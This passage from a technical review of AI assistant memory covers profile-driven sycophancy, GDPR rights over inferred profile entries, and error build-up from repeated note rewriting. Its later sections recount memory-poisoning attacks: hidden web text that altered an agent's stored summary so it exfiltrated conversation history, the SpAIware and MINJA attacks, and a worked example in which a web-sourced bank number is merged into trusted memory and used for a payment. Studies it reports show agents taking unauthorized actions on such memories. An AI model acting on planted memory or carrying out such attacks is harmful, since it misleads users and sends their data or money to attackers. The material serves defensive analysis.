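| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. The profile can't have contained more information about the student, so something else must explain the difference. The most likely cause is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, while the full conversations did not. Testing the same instruction with a different student's profile, or the original profile without the instruction, would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the profile's content.

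The study can't show how much ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini flatter their users today. The researchers had to write their own profiles because the companies don't offer their memory systems through their APIs, and newer models have since replaced those they tested. GPT 5.1's result also suggests that developers can prevent the effect. Still, the finding matters for anyone who tests a model for sycophancy without a profile, since most users of these products have one.

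Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate explanations of American political issues. Adding a student's conversations moved the explanations toward that student's views only when the model could accurately infer those views. The shift was then a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This part of the study used full conversations, but a profile that records someone's politics would give a model the same information in one line.

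### Access, accuracy and erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to much of what these profiles contain, because it covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In 2017, the EU's highest court held in Nowak, a case brought by an exam candidate, that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments. A profile entry like "Probably under financial stress" almost certainly qualifies, even though the user never wrote it. Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of the entries they studied, but each entry was tied to an individual's account, so the share that counts as personal data under the GDPR is probably close to 100%.

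Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their data. Participants in that study used this right, and the researchers found the memory entries by searching the chat records for messages from ChatGPT's memory tool. A background process may write a profile without leaving such a message in any chat. The right still covers that profile, so a company can't fully answer a request with an incomplete summary.

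The law also requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 lets people have errors corrected. This is simple for a stated fact, but a company might defend an inference by arguing that "probably" was a fair estimate at the time. The Nowak judgment offers some guidance because it tied accuracy to the purpose of the data. An exam candidate can't use the right to change wrong answers, because the answers are meant to show what the candidate knew that day. An assistant keeps a profile to describe the user as they are now, so the user has a good argument for correcting a guess that turned out to be false.

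Data about health, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects have stronger protection, and companies usually need explicit consent or another specific exception to process them. The same court held in 2022 that this protection can extend to data that reveal such facts only indirectly. A company whose assistant infers a user's illness from questions about a drug may therefore need the same legal basis as if the user had disclosed the illness directly.

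Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain situations, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on or the company no longer needs the data. It doesn't mention systems that could derive the same data again. If a user deletes an inference but keeps the chats behind it, the next synthesis may recreate it.

OpenAI and Google both confirm this risk in their instructions to users. OpenAI warns that if a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, along with every chat, file and connected source that contains it. "Don't mention this again" reduces how often ChatGPT refers to something but doesn't delete the source. For facts from connected apps, Google similarly tells users to delete the chats and disconnect the app,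 because the fact can come back if either source remains.

Anthropic says that notes in Claude's current memory remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, so the user has to delete both to remove the information. The older daily synthesis handled this better because it removed material from deleted conversations within 24 hours.

Inferences are harder to erase than stated facts because they often have no single source. A user who wants to remove "probably under financial stress" may delete the chat about overdraft fees, but the chats about cheaper apartments and selling the car could lead to the same inference in the next profile. To prevent this while letting users keep their chats, a service would have to store a record of the rejected inference and check each new profile against it. That record would mention the subject the user wanted gone, though the service could keep it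 out of the assistant's prompt.

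## Errors and losses from repeated rewriting

A background process that rewrites a profile every night produces 365 versions in a year. Each version is based on the previous one, so a mistake introduced in March can still be there in December, when other entries may depend on it. Ordinary rewriting can damage a memory store even if no attacker plants false entries.

### One note, three rewrites

Suppose that Marta's assistant saves an accurate note after a conversation, and three consolidation passes then shorten it without consulting the session log:

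| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Marta might move to Porto if her company approves a transfer. She took the train there last week because the airline cancelled her flight. Her colleague Rui lives in Porto. She is allergic to shellfish. |
| First rewrite | Marta might move to Porto for work. She took the train there last week. Her colleague Rui lives in Porto. She is allergic to shellfish. |
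| Second rewrite | Marta is moving to Porto for work. She prefers trains to planes. Her colleague Rui lives in Porto. |
| Third rewrite | Marta is moving to Porto to work with Rui. She prefers to travel by train. |

The second rewrite omits the allergy, a rare but important fact. It also changes "might move" to "is moving," which removes the uncertainty, and treats one train journey as evidence of a preference. The third rewrite adds an unsupported link between Rui and the move.

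Each change looks fairly reasonable when compared with the previous version. The model could mistake the train journey for a preference because the first rewrite had left out the cancelled flight. Someone who reads only the last version sees two fluent sentences, with nothing to indicate that they are uncertain or that the allergy was removed.

A summary can omit facts without distorting any. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about 37 times shorter. It then answered 8 of 20 questions about them correctly and said the information needed for the other 12 was gone. It gave no wrong answers, though with only 20 questions the true rate of wrong answers could be as high as 14%.

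*Fidelity Before Structure* (Tao An, 2026) gives an example in which a programmer asks an assistant to use type hints (labels for the kind of data that code handles) "everywhere," but a summary drops that qualification and records only that the user prefers type hints. In a test with invented conversations, a system that relied on summaries exactly reproduced planted facts 14% of the time, compared with 91% for one that searched the original wording. The exact-match requirement meant that some harmless paraphrases also counted as failures.

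### A simple model of how errors build up

A small model can illustrate why a low error rate per pass isn't enough. The numbers are invented. Suppose that each pass corrupts a correct fact with probability e and never consults the log. The chance that a fact survives n passes is

(1 − e)^n.

With e = 2% and n = 50, about 36% of facts are still correct. A process that gets 98% of facts right each night would therefore corrupt nearly two-thirds of them in seven weeks.

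Now suppose that each pass also repairs a wrong entry with probability r. If w is the share of wrong entries before a pass, the share afterwards is

w′ = w(1 − r) + (1 − w)e.

The share stops changing when repairs balance new errors, which happens at

w = e/(e + r).

If each pass corrupts 2% of correct entries (e) and repairs 20% of wrong ones (r), about 9% of entries are wrong in the long run. Halving e to 1% without any repair would leave 39% of entries wrong after 50 passes, and the share would keep growing. Adding a checker can therefore help more than halving the error rate, even if the checker misses most errors.

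An agent needs access to the log to repair these errors. Nothing in the third version of Marta's note contradicts "is moving," but the log contains the word "might." Claude corrected a mistake in its *Pokémon Red* notes by making this kind of comparison during a pass over them. Omissions are harder to repair because there is no entry to check. The agent has to reread the conversation and notice that the allergy is missing from the store.

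The formula also assumes that the checker can catch any error the writer makes. If the same model does both jobs, it may misread the same sentence the same way each time. Suppose the checker can never catch half of all new errors, while r remains 20% for the others. After 50 passes, about 41% of entries would be wrong instead of 9%, and eventually all of them would be.

### Rewriting the same text again and again

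*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) had language models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. Another model split each result into separate claims and checked them against the original. In one example using Thai, a lorry driver is fined after his load falls off and wrecks a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus has received a $50,000 fine. By the hundredth, a small car has received $50,000 in compensation. The model kept the number but attached it to different things, much as Marta's assistant attached Rui to her move.

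Rephrasing is closer to consolidation than translation is. When Mohamed and colleagues asked models to rephrase 30 news articles while preserving their full meaning, factual accuracy still fell steadily over 100 rounds. In the translation tests, stricter instructions against adding, omitting or changing details reduced the damage, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choice less random. At a temperature near zero, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, so assuming a constant e overstates the loss for some settings. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and current ones would probably drift more slowly. But a consolidation pass usually also has to shorten the text, which means leaving something out.

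In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) tested repeated summarization by having a small model read a long document in pieces and periodically replace its notes with a new summary. At the end, the model recalled between 33% and 56% of twelve facts from the document, and it did worst when it summarized most often. When the system kept the original pieces and searched them for each question, recall stayed near 95%. Colaco and Lahjouji had predicted that errors would grow faster than the number of summaries, but their results don't clearly show this.

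Reminding the model of a lost fact may help only briefly. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), which tested a coding agent, a fact that returned to the context by accident lasted about one more round of summarizing. Du calls the gradual loss of rare details "summarization drift". In Du's example, a rule against calling a production database directly disappears by the third summary.

### A collapse in one step

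A single rewrite can do serious damage that an average error rate would not predict. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model rewrites all its notes at each step. The agent was working on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent scored without any notes.

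The paper calls this context collapse. This is a single case, so chance may explain part of the 6.6-point drop below the score without notes. But the model had deleted more than 99% of the text, including whatever had made the notes useful.

The paper's method, ACE, stores notes as separate items, each with a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. A model writes a few new items at a time, and ordinary code merges them into the list. The model never has to reproduce the whole list, so one bad output can't erase it. Region rewriting carries an intermediate risk, because a collapse would destroy the selected group of entries but leave the rest of the store intact.

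### Notes that became less useful with experience

ACE guards against sudden collapse but may not prevent slower decline. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 2026) tested seven memory systems, including ACE, and each one fell from its best score in at least one setting.

The paper's clearest experiment used puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of colored grids. GPT-5.4 was given the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve without notes, and it updated its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it could solve only 10 of the 19 when it used the notes. When it instead wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19, even after 50 rounds. The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of 54%, but the detailed results show a rate slightly under half.

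Choosing only puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes may have been lucky. A larger test repeated the process ten times with 33 puzzles. Average accuracy with the notes fell from 55.1% after the first round to 38.5% after the tenth. Both figures come from the same puzzles, so this decline doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the puzzles.

Stronger models did not avoid the problem when they managed their own notes:

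| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, so comparing the first and last columns is fairer. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its notes, while the other three models did as well or better without theirs.

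Many of the bad notes were overgeneralizations, in which the models merged lessons from different kinds of task and dropped the conditions under which each one applied. In ALFWorld, a game of household chores, lessons about moving objects misled the agent when it also had to clean them. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the notes included a procedure that kept the agent clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and deleting that procedure raised the agent's success rate.

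To find out which part of the process did the most damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its notes:

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but didn't edit them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
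| Kept the raw records instead | 76.6% |

These figures don't support the paper's claim that rewriting existing notes is the most damaging step. Forbidding rewrites recovered 6.8 points of the 33.4-point gap, and also hiding the old notes recovered another 20. The larger problem seems to be that the model writes new notes to match the earlier mistakes it sees. Deletion helped, so losing notes isn't always harmful. The model lost the remaining 6.6 points when it first turned the records into notes.

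These experiments forced the model to update its notes after every puzzle. A nightly pass that reads only the day's logs and the previous night's notes is more like this version, which failed. A pass that reads many session logs together is closer to the version that used all 19 solutions at once and lost nothing. Ye and colleagues also got good results from a consolidator that works on several sessions at a time and can reread their logs.

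### Searching the full record instead

If the first conversion into notes loses information, a developer could instead keep the session logs and search them when a question arrives, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its advantage is that the system can use the question to select which text to read.

Colaco and Lahjouji argue that when the writer doesn't know which question will come, a memory of B bits has roughly B − H(Q) bits available for any one question, where H(Q) measures the uncertainty about the question. The loss can be much larger for unrelated facts. Storing the answers to 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions takes 1,000 bits, even though H(Q) is only about 10 bits, while storing the answer to one known question takes a single bit. Notes can be much shorter than the record only if the facts overlap or the writer can predict which ones will matter.

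An's main experiment compared the two designs using the same search method and answering model, changing only the stored text. One store held short pieces of the original conversation, and the other held facts, events and decisions that a language model had extracted. On three types of LoCoMo question, the original text scored 43.9% and the extracted entries 28.0%. On LongMemEval, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%.

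Part of the difference came from the size of the pieces. In a separate run with smaller pieces of original text, roughly as long as the extracted entries, the gap on LoCoMo shrank from 16.3 to 9.7 points. The rest came mostly from lost detail. When An deleted random words from the original text, accuracy fell with each reduction, reaching 9.0% when only a fifth of the text remained.

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own similar design, RAW-RAG, with twelve other memory systems. RAW-RAG splits the conversation into overlapping 256-token pieces, finds the 128 closest to the question, and uses a second model to pick the best 15. It scored highest among the memory systems in six of seven comparisons, but some of its leads were tiny. On LongMemEval, it beat Memora, which uses a language model to build more abstract memories, by 0.13 points,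 equivalent to less than one of the 500 questions.

Bao and colleagues also tested rewriting more directly by changing Mem0, a memory system that can update and delete entries, so that it could only add them. Its LoCoMo score rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. Mem0 had rarely changed its stored text before, so this is weak evidence that rewriting does harm, but the updates weren't helping on that test.

### Tokens and waiting time

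Searching the record moves some work to when the user is waiting. Bao and colleagues measured preparation and search times for 110 questions, excluding the time spent writing answers. RAW-RAG took 50 seconds to prepare its store, compared with 4,025 seconds for Mem0. But its searches took about 2.3 seconds per question, while Mem0's took 1.1. If Mem0 prepares its store overnight, the user gets the faster search. MemOS also searched faster than RAW-RAG, but the remaining three systems were slower at both stages. The slowest, EverMemOS, took more than two hours to prepare and about 10 seconds per search.

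Original text also takes up more of the prompt. In An's LoCoMo test, it used an average of 2,127 tokens per question, compared with 1,191 for the extracted entries, and each answer cost 65% more. Original text produced more correct answers, so the cost per 1,000 correct answers was similar, at $12.50 for original text and $11.90 for entries. With a cheaper model answering, original text cost less overall because it needed no extraction.

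Keeping everything has other drawbacks. A company that stores full conversations has more private material to protect and delete. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, warns that agents perform worse when their memory grows without limit, because old errors spread to later tasks. A raw record avoids the errors of rewriting, but it still contains any mistakes the user or the agent made.

### Faults in the tests

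LoCoMo has only ten conversations, each about 16,000 tokens long according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). A current model can read a whole conversation at once, and in An's experiment a model that did so scored 59.9%, higher than both memory designs. LongMemEval is a harder test of memory because each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of conversation. Both benchmarks use mostly machine-generated conversations, which may be tidier than real ones.

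The scoring can also reward forgetting. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) leaves out LoCoMo's trick questions because a system gets full marks on them for replying that no information is available, so removing content can raise its score. In An's results on LongMemEval, a system that kept only the last five turns of conversation scored 93.3% on unanswerable questions but no more than 14% on any other type.

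Small leads can depend on how researchers score an answer. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) found that a 2.02-point gain on LoCoMo, measured by word overlap, became a 0.04-point loss when only the final answer line counted. Scores from separate papers are even harder to compare. An's system scored 43.9% on LoCoMo and RAW-RAG scored 89% to 94%, but An left out the easiest category. Including it raises An's score to 65.1%, and the two systems still use different models and search methods.

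The main weakness of these tests for judging consolidation is that they usually process each conversation once and then ask questions. An's model extracted entries from each part of a conversation but did not repeatedly rewrite them. The comparison therefore shows what can be lost when a conversation is first converted into notes. The puzzle experiments give better evidence about repeated updates.

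### Which questions suit each design

RAW-RAG and Memora had almost the same overall score on LongMemEval, but they did well on different questions:

| What the question asks for | RAW-RAG | Memora |
|---|---|---|
| A detail the user mentioned | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| A detail the assistant mentioned | 98.2% | 78.6% |
| An answer that fits the user's preferences | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Facts from several sessions | 77.7% | 78.2% |
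| The latest version of a changed fact | 91.0% | 97.4% |
| Dates or the order of events | 81.5% | 89.5% |

Searching the record is better for exact details, especially ones that nobody expected to matter. Prepared memory may be better for following changes over time, though the evidence is mixed. Memora's lead on questions about changed facts is about five questions, and in An's test the original text did better on such questions, though the difference could be due to chance.

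Prepared memory has a clearer advantage when a question requires a list. EMem stores short descriptions of events. On MEME, another set of memory tests, it answered 36% of questions that required collecting several facts, compared with 19% to 21% for RAW-RAG. Extracted entries also did better in one of An's tests, by 81% to about 25%, but each fact in that test had been written to fit a single entry, and facts in real conversations rarely fit so neatly.

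Both designs did badly when one change affected other facts, such as a move that makes an old commute irrelevant. On MEME's questions of this kind, RAW-RAG scored about 4% and no other memory system reached 10%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82% correctly when researchers gave it all the relevant passages in order, so the main difficulty was finding them.

An's system correctly declined to answer LoCoMo's unanswerable questions less often with original text (6.5% of the time) than with extracted entries (15.0%). The full record often contains a passage that resembles an answer, and the model uses it.

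Raw records also did well when agents had to complete tasks rather than answer questions about conversations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared them with systems that write general lessons, using seven combinations of models and tasks. Some version of the raw records came first in five, and ACE, one of the lesson-writing systems, came first in the other two. Raw records had more chances to win because the researchers tried up to six ways of selecting or presenting them, but the gaps could be large. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 Mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 79% with ACE and 90% with the full set of records.

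None of these comparisons tests whether an assistant remembers something the user doesn't ask about. If Marta asks for a restaurant near a tram stop, a search for restaurants and trams may miss the conversation about her shellfish allergy. A short profile that is always in the prompt would include the allergy, unless a rewrite had dropped it.

A system can keep both the extracted entries and the original text. When An stored them together, accuracy was 1.4 points lower on LoCoMo and 2.8 points lower on LongMemEval than with the text alone, but neither difference was statistically significant. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) describes a system that searches consolidated facts and adds to the prompt the original turns that the best matches came from. With a design like this, Marta's assistant could always keep her allergy in view and still find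 the word "might" in the original turn before helping her look for a flat in Porto.

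## How merging memories can hide an untrusted source

When a model rewrites a memory, dropping the word "might" hides a user's uncertainty, and dropping "according to a web page" hides the main reason to doubt a claim, because the agent then reads that claim in later sessions alongside things the user said. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "memory provenance laundering" for cases where content from a low-trust source loses that status because a model merges it into an entry that appears trustworthy.

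Laundering removes the note about where a memory came from, such as "from an unknown website," which would give the agent a reason to distrust it. Ordinary memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful content that affects later sessions, may leave that note in place. Laundering can also happen without an attacker, for example when a consolidation pass merges text from a legitimate but outdated web page into a user's notes.

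An attack on an agent's memory can look like an ordinary statement. Many security filters look for prompt injection, text written so that a model will treat it as a command. But a consolidation pass can turn a claim into a plain statement in the agent's own words, which leaves no command to find. Filters have trouble with plausible facts even before any rewriting. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on attacks against agents' memory. The most accurate one detected 84% of attacks with recognizable patterns, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records of past work.

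### New bank details for a supplier

In an invented example, Marta's company buys tiles from a supplier called Telha. She has told her assistant that she pays Telha on the last day of the month and that its account number ends in 2210, and the assistant has saved each fact as a note in its memory store. On Monday, she asks about delivery times. The assistant finds them on a web page that also lists a new account number.

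| When | Text | What it shows about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, in the session log | The page, including "Telha's account now ends in 7731" | The text came from a web search |
| Monday night, after a consolidation pass | "Marta pays Telha on the last day of the month, to the account ending in 7731." | Nothing |
| Month end, in a new session | The same entry, now in the prompt | Nothing |

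When Marta asks the assistant to pay the invoice, it prepares a transfer to the account ending in 7731. That account number came from the page, but the merged memory entry also includes the payment date Marta gave, which makes the whole entry seem to come from her. The page contained no instructions, and its original sentence is no longer in the memory store.

Like Anthropic's Dreams, the consolidation pass replaced an old value with the latest one. This works well when Marta changes hotels, but it also means the latest value replaces the old one even when it comes from a less reliable source.

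### Documented attacks

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack in which a web page altered an agent's own instructions. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for running agents. When a session closes or times out, the service has a model summarize it, including any web pages the agent opened. Later sessions load the summary as part of their system instructions. Hidden text on a web page altered the summary, and in a later session the assistant sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. The first session looked normal to the user because the hidden text targeted only the summarizer.

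The summarizer in this attack ran offline, after the session had ended, but it summarized only that session and didn't merge the result with older notes. Unlike Telha's page, the page in this attack also contained instructions that a filter could have detected. Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional filter off, and Amazon responded that turning it on provides effective protection. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

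In *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes a web page that made ChatGPT call its memory tool during a conversation. The saved memory then caused ChatGPT to send the user's later messages to an attacker. In September 2024, OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data out, but Rehberger noted that web pages could still create memories. He had reported that problem separately in May, and OpenAI had closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

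After his attack on ChatGPT's memory, Rehberger got past Google's safeguards and added lasting memories to Gemini, according to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory*. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that the security company Radware also planted lasting content in ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger's ChatGPT attack wrote to memory during a live session, and the other two attacks appear to have done the same.

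*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which one user corrupts the answers an agent gives to others. It applies to agents that store each request with the reasoning behind the answer and reuse these records as examples for all users. The attacker is an ordinary user who words requests so that the agent writes misleading reasoning, such as treating one patient's records as another's. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent may copy that reasoning. Across three kinds of agent, the attack placed harmful records in memory 98.2% of the time and misled the agent on later requests 76.8% of the time. As in laundering, the harmful text was in the agent's own words, but the agent stored each record as an online write, and no consolidation pass merged it with other records.

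### Tests of consolidation itself

Xu and colleagues tested laundering with pairs of tasks. In the first task, an agent reads outside content and a model turns it into memory. In the second, the agent retrieves the memory and may take a risky action that the user never requested. The agent took the unauthorized action in 28 of 30 invented cases when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the memories.

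Memories can hide where their content came from even when they rarely lead to harmful actions. In a test based on office, travel and banking tasks, 99% of the memories written by a smaller Qwen model presented outside content as the user's history or an established procedure, though they led to unauthorized actions only 8% of the time. A store can therefore fill with such memories before any of them does visible damage. The instructions for writing these memories didn't mention tracking sources, so a product designed with more care might do better.

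Dash, Ge and colleagues tested the summaries that agents write when their context window fills up or a session ends. Agents write some of these summaries offline and interrupt their work to write others. The attacker repeats a claim across several inputs so that the summarizer treats it as important. The paper tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. In OpenClaw, 45% of attempts reached memory and 11% of those affected a later session, or about 5% overall. In HERMES, the figures were 85% and 70%, or about 60% overall. HERMES put its memory into the prompt of every session, while the tested version of OpenClaw had to search for it. Both agents used the same language model, so the difference probably comes from their memory designs.

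*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested Mem0 and LangMem on a casual remark that someone had become an administrator. When they first extracted facts from the conversation, both products stored the remark as a plain fact in all five wordings tried, whereas a store that kept the original text preserved its tentative tone. The same thing happened with a promotion that had been real but was no longer current, so the harm didn't depend on an attacker.

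None of these studies tested a scheduled pass that merges notes from many sessions, as Anthropic's Dreams does. The Dreams documentation describes no trust labels, so the risk is plausible but of unknown size.

### The lowest label wins

An old rule from computer security would have stopped the payment to Telha's new account. Kenneth Biba developed his integrity model in the 1970s to keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Under its low-water-mark rule, a process that reads low-trust data drops to the trust level of that data, and from then on it can't write to anything at a higher level. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, applies Biba's principle to agents' memory. For a merged entry, the rule becomes

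label(entry) = the lowest label among its sources.

Because one source of the Telha entry is a web page, the whole entry becomes untrusted. This protects the payment, but it also makes the payment date untrusted, even though Marta supplied it herself.

Labels sink quickly as entries combine more sources. If a share p of sources is untrusted and an entry draws on n independent sources, the chance that it becomes untrusted is

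1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 5%:

| Sources per entry | Entries that become untrusted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Repeated passes make this worse because the rule never raises a label. If each pass combines entries in groups of four, an entry draws on 64 original sources after three passes, and 96% of entries are untrusted. The formula overstates the problem if untrusted sources cluster around a few topics, such as web research on suppliers. But the assumed 5% share of untrusted sources may be too low for an assistant that reads email and web pages all day.

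Biba's rule, applied strictly, is even more restrictive because it lowers the trust level of the process as well as the entry. After reading one web page among 100 session logs, a consolidating model could no longer write trusted entries. Labeling each entry by its own sources is more practical but less safe. Anything in a model's prompt can affect anything it writes, so the web page could influence an entry that doesn't cite it.

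Xu and colleagues go further and label each claim. The account number in the Telha entry would then be labeled untrusted, while the payment date would keep Marta's authority. If each claim has only one source, the untrusted share stays at 5%. The software has to match each claim to the sources that support it. When it can't, it gives the claim the lowest label among the possible sources.

A system also needs a way to raise labels. Louck's system lets an agent act on an untrusted value if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as a company's supplier register and a bank. Ten web pages that give the same number don't meet this requirement. Without this option, agents completed 77% of legitimate tasks instead of 96%. Kwon also found that a second source helped. When three models could check a false memory against a directory, they made no wrong decisions and didn't have to refer any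 requests to a person. The directory in that test was always right, but a real one may not be.

### Keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart

Keeping separate stores avoids much of this problem. One store could hold what Marta said and another what the assistant read elsewhere, with a separate consolidation pass for each. The old and new account numbers would both survive, so the assistant could notice the conflict and ask her which is right. But facts about Telha would stay divided between the stores, and neither pass could remove duplicates across them.

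The two stores also have to stay separate during sessions. If the assistant reads both and then saves a note in the trusted store, it can copy the new account number from the untrusted store into that note. Under Biba's rule, an agent that had read the untrusted store could write only to that store for the rest of the session.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a read-only store for an organization and stores for individual users that agents can edit. If a company kept verified supplier accounts in the read-only store, no session could alter them. But if the company filled that store with the output of a pass that had already merged in Telha's web page, the read-only setting would protect the wrong number. The agent could also follow a conflicting entry in the user's store instead.

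Separating memory by user would block MINJA, which relies on a shared store, but it doesn't stop untrusted content from entering through a user's own session. Unit 42's attack worked even though each user had separate memory, because the victim had given the assistant the link to the malicious page.

Another approach keeps everything in one store and ranks untrusted entries lower in searches. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested this in a system where an entry could earn at most 0.45 points for closeness of meaning. The version meant to resist attack subtracted 0.245 points from untrusted entries. The paper found that a penalty large enough to stop an attacker who tailors text to likely questions also shut out ordinary untrusted content. If Telha published its delivery times only on its website, the assistant would have trouble finding them in its memory.

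### Links and labels

A source link records where an entry came from but doesn't limit what an agent does with the entry. Auto-Dreamer's entries have these links, and Anthropic's managed memory logs which agent and session each memory came from. For the Telha entry, a link to Monday's session would be too coarse, because that session contains both Marta's messages and the web page. A link to the page itself would help only if the agent followed it before paying.

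Links are more useful for cleaning up afterward. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that deleting a source's original text isn't enough, because traces remain in the summaries a system derived from it. If Telha's page turned out to be fake, links would let an operator find every entry based on it.

An agent may ignore a source even when a memory entry names it. Kwon gave five models a false note that a user was an administrator, then had them decide on that user's access requests. They wrongly granted 81% of the requests, the most that the false note could justify. Adding that the claim came from a user substantially lowered this rate for only one model, to 47%. Falsely attributing the claim to an official "system of record" made no difference.

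Warnings written into the entry worked better, but not well enough. When Kwon put an "unverified" tag next to Mem0's version of the claim, wrong approvals fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. An explicit instruction not to trust the memory eliminated wrong approvals, but it also made the models refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

The link can also be wrong. If the assistant copies Telha's new number into Marta's address book and reads it there a month later, the link points to the address book, which is a trusted tool. In Louck's tests on three models, defenses that relied on links let 74% of such attacks through. When the agent had paraphrased the content and its source was unclear, allowing the action by default let 78% of attacks succeed, while refusing it by default also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear source. Louck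 built these versions of the rival defenses, so the exact rates may not apply to other versions.

### Why a model may drop a label

A developer could instead tell the consolidating model to write a trust label into each entry. Xu and colleagues tried this without any software to enforce the labels. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, unauthorized actions rose from 87% to 97% of cases, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they stayed at 100%. These results don't show how often the models omitted the labels and how often the agent ignored them, but either failure would make the labels ineffective.

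A model may omit a note's source during consolidation because the prompt usually also calls for shorter notes, and "from a web page" looks like a detail the model can cut. When the model combines a sentence from Marta with one from a website, neither source label fits the result. Dash, Ge and colleagues point out that models can't reliably determine which of several texts in a prompt a claim came from. An outside text may also include a false label, such as "confirmed by the user," which the model could copy.

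Better instructions can reduce the problem. When Kwon told the extracting model to preserve any uncertainty the speaker expressed, wrong approvals based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and confident statements from reliable sources remained usable. But this instruction doesn't help against an attacker who writes a confident lie.

It is safer for ordinary software to store the label in a field that the model can't edit. Louck tested this with Mem0, which rewrites text as it stores it. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 trials without protection, and in none when labels were stored outside the text. In both cases, 95 of 96 legitimate actions went ahead.

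The software still needs a record of which sources went into each entry. It can rely on the model to cite them, but one missing citation can give an entry a higher trust label than it should have. Louck's software instead counts everything the model read as a source, so more entries get low trust labels.

### Limiting what a memory can authorize

Sinking labels do less damage if untrusted entries remain readable and only certain actions require a high label. Xu and colleagues use six trust levels. From lowest to highest, they are unknown, external content, trusted tool, user history, user confirmation and system. Before the agent acts, software checks the memories that support the action against these minimums:

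| Action | Lowest label that can support it |
|---|---|
| Searching or reading a page | External content |
| Opening a saved workflow or going to an account | User history |
| Sending, posting, deleting, buying or changing a password | User confirmation |

In the Telha case, the software would trace the account number in the proposed transfer to the web page and block the payment until Marta confirmed that number. Her earlier confirmation of the payment date wouldn't count. Louck's version also ties each approval to a particular tool, value and amount, and lets the agent use it only once. If the account number changed after Marta approved the transfer, her approval would no longer apply.

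In their main tests, Xu and colleagues' system blocked every unauthorized action and allowed every confirmed one when the labels were intact. The test design nearly guaranteed this result, because every legitimate action came with a confirmation record and no attack did. The tests with damaged records are more informative. Removing 20% of the source labels let no attacks succeed, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. Forging 10% of the confirmations let about 9% of attacks succeed, and marking 10% of risky actions as less risky let about 11% of attacks succeed. The method therefore depends on the software that records sources and approvals, and an attacker who can alter those records can get around it.

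The system can also block a legitimate action because it fails to retrieve the right memory. When Xu and colleagues added 20 distracting entries, the system allowed 79% of confirmed actions when it retrieved ten entries and 99% when it retrieved 20. The check itself took only a fraction of a millisecond. The larger burden is how often the user has to confirm something, especially after trust labels have been lowered.

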